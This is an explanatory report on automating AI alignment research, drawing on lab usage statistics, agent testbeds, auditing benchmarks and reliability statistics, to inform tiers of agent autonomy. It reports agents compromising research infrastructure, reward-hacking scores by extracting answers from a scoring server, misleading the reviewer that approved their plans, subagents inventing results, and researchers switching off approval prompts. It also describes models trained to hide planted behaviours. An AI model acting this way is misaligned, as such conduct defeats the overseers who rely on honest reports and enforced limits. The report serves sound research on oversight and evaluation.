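OpenAI describes its progress in terms of job titles. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements.

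OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The automated researcher it plans for 2028 would also set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision (Fortune, 2026). The move from intern to researcher would therefore involve more authority as well as more skill. OpenAI has set a target date for this move, which is different from setting a threshold of evidence for it.

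The intern still needs a lot of help. Over a six-month period, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also says that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so the share is probably higher for the tasks lasting several days that the definition includes.

OpenAI's method of counting successes also makes the figure less informative about alignment research. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. This makes sense for measuring success, but it probably removes much of the fuzzy work that is hard to supervise. The intervention rate on such work could be higher because the agents do worse, or lower because people don't notice when they should step in.

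OpenAI's other numbers show how quickly autonomy can grow through use. Before June 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than the humans worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices.

People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. That small fraction is weaker evidence of limited autonomy than it looks, because OpenAI measured it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. A decision to drop a research direction takes one sentence, while the code to test it may run to thousands of lines, so planning would be a tiny share of the text even if agents did a good deal of it.

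Some of OpenAI's limits did come from deliberate decisions. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service used by its training runs and restored it with tighter restrictions. On 7 August it confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because of evidence about the model's hacking ability. Over the following week, the processors allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2 percent, but the allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85 percent of the decline. A laboratory that moves one model to a lower tier should expect its researchers to shift work to another, which is acceptable only if evidence supports giving the other model that work.

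### Who proposes and who decides

The best account of how people and agents divide decisions comes from a smaller project, the development of a large language model for research and engineering. *Atria Dawn* (Guo, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes that project and analyses agent logs and 769 task records from 56 participants. The participants used AI in 96.5 percent of the tasks whose records made clear whether AI was used.

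Agents proposed nearly two thirds of the methods and parameters, but humans made the final choice in 85.5 percent of cases. Humans had the final say on goals and scope in 93.4 percent of cases, and on acceptance criteria, the standards for deciding whether work is good enough, in 81.9 percent. It is worrying that human control was weakest over acceptance criteria, because Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in a metric spreads to all the work that relies on it.

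People resolved 76 percent of the 588 serious difficulties recorded during tasks, mostly by adding context or diagnosing what had gone wrong. They took over the work in only 0.7 percent of cases. OpenAI doesn't break down its interventions, but if they are similar, most are probably advice.

Over four weeks in August and September 2026, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5. The agents gained autonomy in that they worked longer without being checked, which is one of the things a tier sets, but they gained no authority over goals or methods. Guo and colleagues argue that the rise is not growing autonomy, because each human judgement now carries through more actions. They concede, however, that no single person can closely check all the agent work now behind a decision.

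They also admit that many researchers ran the agents in modes that skip the usual requests for approval, so that long runs wouldn't stall while waiting for a person. In practice, "convenience, rather than any deliberate allocation of authority" set the limits of the agents' permissions. Anthropic and OpenAI are not known to have made a comparable admission, and their controls may well be tighter. But researchers everywhere have the same incentive to switch off approval requests, because a request that arrives at two in the morning can waste a night of computing time, and a researcher who switches them off sees the benefit the next day.

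### Whether safety research speeds up as much

All these figures cover AI research in general. As of December 2026, no developer is known to have published an automation level, a success rate or an intervention rate for alignment research alone. This gap is serious because the case for automating alignment work depends on alignment work keeping up with capability work.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Alan Chan and colleagues argue that existing data, mostly capability benchmarks, may not reflect how much automation happens in practice or what its consequences are, and they propose metrics to fill that gap. One of their metrics for the extent of automation is the capital share of R&D spending, roughly the part spent on things like computing power rather than people. If a laboratory spends $60 million on computing and $40 million on researchers, its capital share is 60 percent. A rise to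 80 percent might mean that machines are replacing human labour, or that the laboratory is training a bigger model.

The most important metrics for widening autonomy in steps measure the effects of automating AI R&D. Chan and colleagues ask whether automation speeds up progress in capabilities more than in safety, and whether the ability to oversee R&D keeps pace as it accelerates. Answering the second question requires comparing figures over time, because a single month's figures would not show if agents' output had doubled while the number of problems people catch had stayed the same.

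Safety research can speed up and still fall behind capability research. Suppose that, without automation, a dangerous system is four years away and making it safe would also take four years. If automation doubles the pace of capability research, the system arrives in two years. If it makes safety research only 1.5 times as fast, those two years produce three years' worth of safety work, one year less than needed.

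The capability half of that comparison now has an outside estimate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so even well-informed outsiders can be far off.

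The closest thing to a figure for safety research is Anthropic's division of computing power. In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6 percent of the computing for AI R&D and about 12 percent of that for AI-driven AI R&D. If the second category is part of the first, safety computing was about twice as likely to be AI-driven as R&D computing overall. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that safety researchers are no slower than their colleagues to use agents. But the figures cover only one week, and they measure an input to research. Anthropic cautions, as Raj notes in *AI is now building AI*, that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing.

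### What a ladder's designer can use

The designer can use these figures as a baseline. Where agents already take dozens of actions between prompts, a bottom tier that requires approval for each action would greatly reduce their freedom, and researchers would have a strong reason to get round it. The laboratory would have to enforce the limit in its infrastructure, because if anyone can switch it off, someone will do so to meet a deadline. The designer could also list the kinds of decision that people still make, such as setting goals and acceptance criteria, and formally reserve them for people before agents start making them too.

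The same figures are poor grounds for giving an agent more autonomy. An experiment counts towards "leads" even if it is subtly wrong. People may intervene less because the agents have improved or because they themselves are busier, so the designer needs somebody to recheck a sample of the work that nobody corrected. The measures also combine alignment research with everything else, so an agent that is good at fixing training infrastructure could raise the average and look ready to interpret evidence about scheming.

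Outsiders can't yet check much of this. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, found in *When AI Builds AI* that the public evidence came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. But access doesn't guarantee that evaluators can publish what they find. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Even with the redacted material, METR and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain about what much of it meant.

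## What have testbeds shown about automated alignment researchers?

Researchers can judge the quality of an agent's work in a testbed, which they can't do from a laboratory's usage statistics. The results so far are mixed. Agents have beaten human researchers at improving scores on fixed alignment metrics, though the contests favoured the agents. Without a fixed metric to improve, agents running on one of the same models could not write research papers that experts would accept.

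### Two testbeds with a fixed score

One of the two main testbeds is about weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. It stands in for humans supervising AI more capable than they are. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used an open model with about half a billion parameters as the teacher and one with about four billion as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

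They measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it learns from the correct answers instead of the teacher's guesses. With a teacher score of 60 percent, a student score of 75 percent and a ceiling of 80 percent, the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher.

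Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this in parallel. Each had its own sandbox, a closed computing environment, and they shared findings and code through a forum and a common store. The researchers removed the correct answers from the sandboxes, so agents had to send their predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

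The other main testbed covers ten alignment failures that public benchmarks already measure. They include deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, picked a small open model that still had plenty of room to improve. A run then went like this:

1. Four "librarian" agents read the research literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods.
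2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each chose a method and described it in a short paper, which the system froze before any result came in.
3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected any method that copied a stronger model's behaviour or used benchmark data. A second monitor checked that the code matched the paper.
4. The method trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
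5. A separate evaluator scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could see it.

The agents repeated steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to work on. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the share of the safety headroom that the method had closed, and then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which for *n* benchmarks is the *n*th root of their product:

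score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose one method for reducing flattery closes 50 percent of the headroom on two benchmarks and none on a third, while a second method closes 30 percent on all three. An ordinary average would put the first method ahead, at 33 percent to 30. With a geometric mean, the first method scores zero, because one of the numbers being multiplied is zero, and the second still scores 30 percent. Even if the first method closed 1 percent on the third benchmark, it would score only about 14 percent. An agent therefore can't score well by fixing the easy benchmarks and ignoring a hard one.

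### Were the improvements real?

A method can raise scores on the benchmarks an agent is working on without making the model much safer, so Chen and colleagues reserved one *held-out benchmark* for each failure, which the agents never saw. It had to test the same underlying behaviour with different material. For prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing, the held-out benchmark switched to a setting in which the model used tools. For power seeking, it was only an unseen set of games from a benchmark the agents were already working on, so generalising to it was much easier.

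For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. This seems to depend on giving the agents several benchmarks to improve at once, since the gains did not generalise when they optimised only one.

Chen and colleagues then used the held-out results to choose one of the leading methods for each failure and tested it in two more ways. They first applied it to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, and the improvement persisted. They then used Petri, the behavioural audit, in which an AI auditor invented a scenario meant to provoke the failure and talked to the model for one, three or five turns. An AI judge scored the worst thing the model did on a scale from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every combination of failure and conversation length.

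The Petri results are probably the best evidence in the study, because nobody used Petri to select these methods. But Claude models did the research, monitored it, played the auditor and judged the transcripts. If the models share a blind spot, for instance about what counts as flattery, they would miss the same thing in all four roles.

The capability check is meant to stop an agent from making a model safe by making it useless, but it catches only large drops in capability. The evaluator tested every trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, and disqualified a method if the model's 95 percent confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the original model's. Those intervals are wide because each test has only a few hundred questions. Chen and colleagues calculate that a score has to drop by more than roughly 11 to 13 points before the check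 catches it.

Knowledge held up on eight of the ten failures and mathematics on seven, but instruction following got worse on all ten, which is unlikely to be due to chance. On five, it fell by 9.5 to 12 points, and the method still passed the check each time. A laboratory that made this check a condition for promoting an agent would be accepting methods that probably make models noticeably worse at following instructions.

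Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't certify that capability is unchanged. In their blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they wrote that an objective benchmark decides whether a fix works, "not a fallible human". The paper refers more modestly to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance. That wording is more accurate, because fallible humans chose the benchmarks and validated each one by inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses.

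### How fair was the contest with people?

Neither study compared agents with people on equal terms. In the weak-to-strong study, the two humans tuned already published methods, while the agents could invent their own. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total.

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented these ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the best agent method closed more of the headroom than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run,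 while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

The human researchers never saw a result, though, so a person who misjudged one detail could not correct it, while an agent whose first method failed could read the scores and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, roughly as one would expect from first drafts that nobody could debug. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours to overtake the best human idea.

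Chance also raised the agents' figure, which is the best of about 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues point out that the best of many noisy scores is biased upwards. If all 150 methods truly closed 20 percent of the headroom, and each measurement had random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would typically be about 28 percent. The humans had only about four ideas per failure, so chance would have raised their figure much less. The agents' success on the held-out benchmark and in Petri shows that their gains were not all luck, but those tests don't compare the agents with the humans.

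For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They think it supports a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search through methods at a scale people can't match, and people refine what the agents find.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether agents need people to suggest research directions. Wen and colleagues gave each of their nine agents a different starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, and according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) they reached only about three times the human score. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that each started from a human researcher's idea and 30 that did not, and found no real difference.

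The most likely explanation is that Chen and colleagues' agents already had human guidance from the literature. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods built on one published technique. On power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimisation, a standard way of training a model on pairs of better and worse answers. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7 percent of the headroom, down from 29.4 percent. So agents may need little guidance on a failure that the field has studied for years, but this is weak evidence about a new failure that has no literature.

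Agents can produce less familiar methods when required to. In two extra runs, on sycophancy and power seeking, an AI judge rejected any proposal it classed as too familiar. The winning methods were more novel than the human ideas and did at least as well on the benchmarks. But in the Petri audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

Two smaller findings matter for deciding what a tier should allow. Chen and colleagues detected no harm to the agents' performance when they removed internet access, which would help a laboratory that wants to keep a low tier offline. However, they tested this in a single run, and the result may only show that the survey already contained what the agents needed. Wen and colleagues found in early trials that forcing agents through a fixed sequence of steps made them perform worse. A laboratory that dictates the workflow on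 a low tier may therefore underestimate what the same agent will do, whether helpful or harmful, once it can choose its own workflow.

### How the agents cheated

Agents cheated in both studies. Wen and colleagues report that their agents found several ways to raise the PGR without solving the problem, none of which the team had predicted. On mathematics questions, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On programming questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked.

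One trick was to extract correct answers from the scoring server. An agent could submit its predictions, change one answer and resubmit. Whichever version scored higher contained the right answer. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks again.

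The researchers detected and disqualified these entries. But tests on harder or unfamiliar questions were not enough to expose them, because some of the shortcuts worked there too. For example, if the most common answer is usually right in one set of mathematics problems, it's probably usually right in the next set. Wen and colleagues conclude that future work should test agents' ideas on entirely new datasets, which would at least catch the shortcuts that depend on one kind of problem.

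Chen and colleagues designed their testbed with this experience in mind. Their agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, and never saw the test questions. After each run, a monitor read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, and Opus 4.8 reviewed every suspicious case. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 trajectories, or 2.4 percent. Some of those cases fell into more than one category:

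- In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would give it a higher score.
- In 10, it built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark.
- In 8, it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans, for instance by describing a forbidden step as something harmless.

None of the confirmed attempts became the reported method for any failure, and only one reached the top three on its leaderboard. That attempt was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well.

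The total combines offences that differ in seriousness. Resubmitting a method in the hope of a lucky score exploits the scoring, but it mostly wastes time. The eight attempts to mislead the reviewer are fewer but much more worrying, because a tier's limits depend on the agent describing its plans honestly. A ladder that demoted agents on the total alone would treat both offences as equally serious.

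The count also includes only what the monitor caught. The monitor was Opus 4.8, reviewing the work of other copies of Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to evade detection. Even a perfect count would describe only agents in this setting, with these incentives.

### From small models to production

Wen and colleagues tested two methods that the agents had developed on chat replies on mathematics and programming. The better method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where it scored about twice as high as the human-tuned methods. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at programming. It relied on the student's own first guesses, which were poor for code.

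Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues call it "one of" the top performers, with a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. The method that reached 0.97 was apparently never tested at the scale of Sonnet 4.

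The method failed because it needed the large model to have clear initial preferences between replies, and on production data those preferences were too weak to be useful. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences badly, since they tried only one simple way of asking. But they also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data used to develop them.

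Evidence from the weak-to-strong testbed could therefore justify a tier of autonomy in which agents devise and test their own methods on small models, as long as they cannot access the answers and a person inspects the best-performing methods. Using one of those methods in production would require a new test there, and the evidence gives even less support for letting the agents decide that a method is ready.

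Chen and colleagues got further with a production model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 was slightly weaker than this version of Opus, scoring 156 to its 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. This setup resembles the programme in which each agent helps to align its successor.

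The agent could create training data but could not change the training method. It had to reduce all ten failures together, and the system rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made the model more aware that it was being evaluated. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used around 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8 scores 72 percent after full alignment training.

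This is the most impressive result in either study, but also the easiest to overrate. The agent was optimising its score on Petri, so Petri no longer served as an independent check. Anthropic describes the winning solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but this is less remarkable than it sounds because production training has to do far more than score well on ten failures. Chen and colleagues caution that the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment, and they did not test whether any of their gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

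Their work could support a tier on which agents choose and run training methods for failures that people have already defined, on models that nobody is using. It might also justify letting an agent propose training data for a production model, if a person approves the result and separate tests follow. It does not support letting agents decide which failures matter, because people had decided that before the agents started. It also could not show that a model is free of failures for which there is no benchmark, and scheming was not among the ten failures covered.

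### What happens without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, evaluated agents without a fixed score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and researchers who had written the paper then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agent can't look up the answer because the paper is unpublished, and its reviewer has spent months on the same problem.

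One question, which bears directly on alignment, was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's internal weights. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data is receiving unfamiliar inputs. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI computing, processors for experiments and full internet access.

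The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that did so well on the ten alignment failures. They did all the engineering, surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Humans helped them only with logistical problems, such as a bug in the software that ran them. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

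The reviewers rated both papers poorly, giving the paper on personalities 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and much like their own early approaches. But the agents made poor decisions about how to pursue those ideas. They tested the most ambitious ones on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results disappointed, and wrote up a negative finding as if it were conclusive. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five.

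Criticism didn't help the agents much. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, whereas a human researcher with days left might have started again. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

This contrast is the most useful thing the testbeds have shown so far. When a task has a fixed score, an agent can try many bad ideas and lose little, because the score shows which ones work. Without a fixed score, the agent has to recognise for itself when an experiment was too small or a line of work is finished, and Opus 4.8 was bad at this. The two studies also used different software, and Chen and colleagues had five agents sharing results, but the change of task looks like the main reason the outcomes differed.

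The agents' failures had little to do with dishonesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents readily gave up attractive claims that the evidence did not support. Subagents, the helpers to which an agent delegates work, invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. A laboratory that considered only agents' records of violations might have given these two more autonomy despite their failures.

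The agents also lost track of instructions as the days passed. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and the agents acknowledged rules about exploration time and then ignored them. A page limit is trivial, but if a tier's restrictions are also written instructions in a long project, an agent could break them after several days without any bad intention.

The evidence is thin. It comes from five runs, two of them pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which they disclose as a possible bias. The agents had to hand in a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Runs with more reasoning effort produced better papers than the pilots, so later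 models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

They repeated one of the two questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software. That agent found a more realistic dataset but made most of the same mistakes. It also spent its whole AI budget in just over two days, the opposite of what the Claude agents had done.

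These results could support a tier of autonomy in which an agent surveys the literature, suggests hypotheses, and builds and runs experiments that a person has designed. They are also a reason not to let an agent choose which evidence would answer a question or decide when a question is closed. An overall safety assessment consists largely of such decisions.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports similar findings for benchmark creation. Humans still played a pivotal role in directing the research agents, particularly in coming up with ideas. The project also produced HackBench, which tests whether agents can locate hacks, and current agents did not do this well enough. In the testbeds with a fixed score, people had built the benchmarks and anticipated at least some of the cheating. If an agent took over those jobs, it would be doing the work for which the evidence of its ability is weakest.

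### Testbeds with planted properties

Some alignment research involves looking for problems without knowing in advance what they are. Researchers can still build a testbed for this work by deliberately putting a flaw or hidden aim, called a *planted property*, into a model, so that they know the right answer. An agent then investigates the model without being told what is wrong with it.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three agents that do this work and three environments for testing them. Because agents can repeat an investigation many times, researchers can compare an agent's average results with and without a particular tool. Doing this with human investigators would be slow and expensive, and a person who has found the flaw once can't repeat the search without already knowing the answer.

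Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extended the approach to 56 language models with hidden behaviours, some subtle and some overt. They also trained models not to confess. Their investigator agent works on its own with the tools researchers give it. The most effective tools used other AI models to generate varied prompts for the model under investigation. Some tools that had performed well on their own did not help the agent. A laboratory should therefore test an agent together with its tools.

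The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It found the behaviour more easily in models that had learned it from synthetic documents than in those that had learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confession made the task harder. If a laboratory required an agent to find 80 percent of planted behaviours, it would also have to specify how to plant them, because the preparation of the models affects how hard that mark is to reach.

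Tests on models with planted behaviours can support a tier of autonomy in which agents search new models for hidden behaviours and report what they find. If an agent reports that a model gives worse advice to users who mention their age, a person can check by trying a few prompts. A report that the model has no hidden behaviour is much harder to use. Researchers can't count how many behaviours the agent missed on a new model, so they would have to estimate this from its miss rate on the 56 test models. That rate carries over only if the new model's flaws are about as easy to find as the planted ones.

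## How much evidence should a threshold demand?

Suppose a laboratory will stop reading every line of an agent's code once the agent has shown that it rarely fabricates results. The laboratory has to decide what rate of fabrication is low enough, and how many tasks the agent must complete to show that it meets that rate. An agent that fabricates one result in 50 still has about a 36 percent chance of completing 50 tasks without fabricating any.

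### Counting clean tasks

The simplest calculation assumes that every task carries the same probability of failure, *p*, and that tasks are independent, so failing one makes the agent no more likely to fail another. The chance of *n* clean tasks in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance only 5 percent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a laboratory that observes 300 tasks without a failure can claim with 95 percent confidence that the agent fails less than once in 100 tasks. It needs about 3,000 such tasks to claim a failure rate below one in 1,000.

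The rule can also reject good agents. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks is ten times better than that limit, but it has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tasks. A laboratory could allow one failure, but it would then need about 4,700 tasks to support the same claim, or 6,300 if it allowed two. It should decide how many failures to allow before the test starts, because extending the test whenever the agent fails gives the agent extra chances to pass.

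These numbers hold only if reviewers notice every failure. If reviewers catch a share *d* of failures, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). When they catch half, the number of clean tasks needed doubles from 3,000 to 6,000.

The laboratory can estimate *d* by planting errors, but the estimate is uncertain. If reviewers find 25 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 63 percent. At 37 percent, the laboratory needs about 8,200 clean tasks. The planted errors must also be as hard to spot as real ones. Reviewers may catch nearly every invented number but almost never notice a badly chosen comparison. If reviewers never catch a certain kind of mistake, clean tasks provide no evidence about it, however many there are.

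### When the tasks resemble each other

Tasks in a testbed are seldom independent. If an agent misunderstands how a piece of software handles missing data, it will probably repeat the mistake in every experiment that uses the software. Statisticians correct for this with a *design effect*. For groups of *m* tasks, with a correlation ρ between the outcomes within each group,

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

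When ρ is 0, the outcomes of the tasks in a group are unrelated, and when it is 1, the tasks all succeed or all fail.

If an AI completes 1,000 tasks without a failure, but the tasks fall into 20 groups of 50 with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the effective sample is 1,000/(1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 93 tasks. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises more than tenfold, from 0.3 percent to about 3.2 percent.

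Adding more tasks to the same 20 groups barely helps, because the effective sample can never exceed 20/0.2, or 100. If the laboratory instead spreads the original 1,000 tasks over 200 groups of five, the effective sample is about 556 and the bound falls to 0.54 percent. A threshold should therefore specify how many different kinds of task the agent must complete, as well as the total number of tasks.

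The formula is only a rough guide when there are no failures, and the laboratory can't estimate the correlation ρ from a clean record, because clustering can't be observed until some failures occur. It could instead estimate ρ from weaker agents that failed more often, or assume a cautiously high value.

Engineers have the same problem with safety-critical software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) discusses examples from nuclear plants and self-driving cars. Failures can cluster because a series of similar inputs triggers the same fault, or because one failure corrupts the program's internal state and makes another failure more likely. A research agent that keeps notes between sessions could have a similar problem, since one false note could mislead it for days.

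Salako and Zhao calculate the least confidence that an assessor can justify while doubting that the tests are independent. They find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, but that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in a system should eventually become *less* confident as clean results accumulate. A system might also produce a long clean run if its failures came in rare, long bursts and no burst had started yet. In some of their scenarios, a system that has failed a few times deserves more confidence than one that has never failed, perhaps partly because isolated failures are evidence against bursts. Even so, they find that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed to support a claim.

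### What a published count supports

Few developers have published counts detailed enough for these methods. Chen and colleagues, whose agents devised fixes for alignment failures in small models, confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 trajectories, or 2.4 percent. If the trajectories are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is 1.8 to 3.3 percent.

The trajectories probably aren't independent, because agents working on the same failure shared their results. If the trajectories formed ten equal groups, one for each alignment failure, with a correlation of just 0.02 within each group, the interval would widen to about 1.3 to 4.5 percent. If the monitor also caught only half the cheating, the interval would become 2.6 to 9 percent.

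The count of one serious offence is more useful for a threshold than the total. In eight trajectories, or 0.5 percent, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. The interval around that rate is about 0.25 to 1 percent, assuming the trajectories are independent. A laboratory that allowed one such attempt in 1,000 tasks could reject these agents with some confidence, since even the bottom of the interval is two and a half times the limit. A handful of failures can be enough to show that an agent exceeds a strict limit, although showing that it meets one takes thousands of clean tasks.

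A threshold should fix the definition of failure as well as the permitted rate. The monitor rated suspicion from 1 to 5, and Chen and colleagues counted ratings of 4 and above as failures. If an agent considered a shortcut and then rejected it, the monitor was supposed to give a 3, which did not count. This cutoff is reasonable, but a laboratory could make a new model look more honest than the last one by moving it.

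### Repeated attempts and lucky winners

An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing a test that requires 95 percent confidence. If it can retake the test with fresh tasks, its chance of passing at least once rises to 40 percent after ten attempts and 64 percent after twenty. Testing ten equally unreliable agents and promoting any that pass has the same effect. To keep the overall chance at 5 percent across ten attempts, the laboratory would have to limit the chance on each to 0.5 percent, which raises the requirement from 3,000 tasks without a failure to about 5,300.

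Searching for a good model can amount to taking the same test hundreds of times, even if nobody thinks of it that way. In a larger experiment, Chen and colleagues had twelve agents spend a week reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour in an open model with 72 billion parameters. The evaluator scored 227 trained models and rejected any that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. The limit was 1.005 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more needless refusals. The winning model scored 1.015, above the limit, but it passed because its confidence interval, 1.004 to 1.030, started just below the limit.

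Twelve models had higher safety scores than the winner, but the evaluator rejected all of them at least partly for refusing too much. The agents' search was pushing models towards the refusal limit, where small measurement errors determine which ones pass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the winner's verdict "carries real measurement noise".

This check, like the capability check in the main study, rejects a model only if the whole interval lies beyond the limit, so a model passes more easily when there is less evidence. Promotion should instead require the whole interval to lie on the safe side of the limit, a test the winning model would have failed.

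Judging the chosen agent on held-out tasks also reduces the effect of luck. The laboratory would still have to record every attempt, because an agent that gets nine tries at the held-out test is more likely to pass by luck than one that gets a single try.

### What carries over to a new model

Old evidence gets weaker whenever the model changes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that repairing a program can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could be than the original. They saw no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the program for a long time without a failure. Training a new model changes much more than a typical repair does.

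A laboratory might argue that its training methods have always produced trustworthy agents. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much a record like that is worth. If a method has succeeded in all *n* attempts, and one started with no opinion about how good it was, the probability that it succeeds next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After five trustworthy models, the probability that the sixth is untrustworthy is 1/7, or about 14 percent. Littlewood and Strigini think such estimates are probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in some important way.

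Assessing every new model from scratch would waste useful evidence from earlier ones, especially when new models arrive every few months. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced…* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for using an old system's failure history to assess its replacement. The method relies on evidence that the replacement is no worse than the old system.

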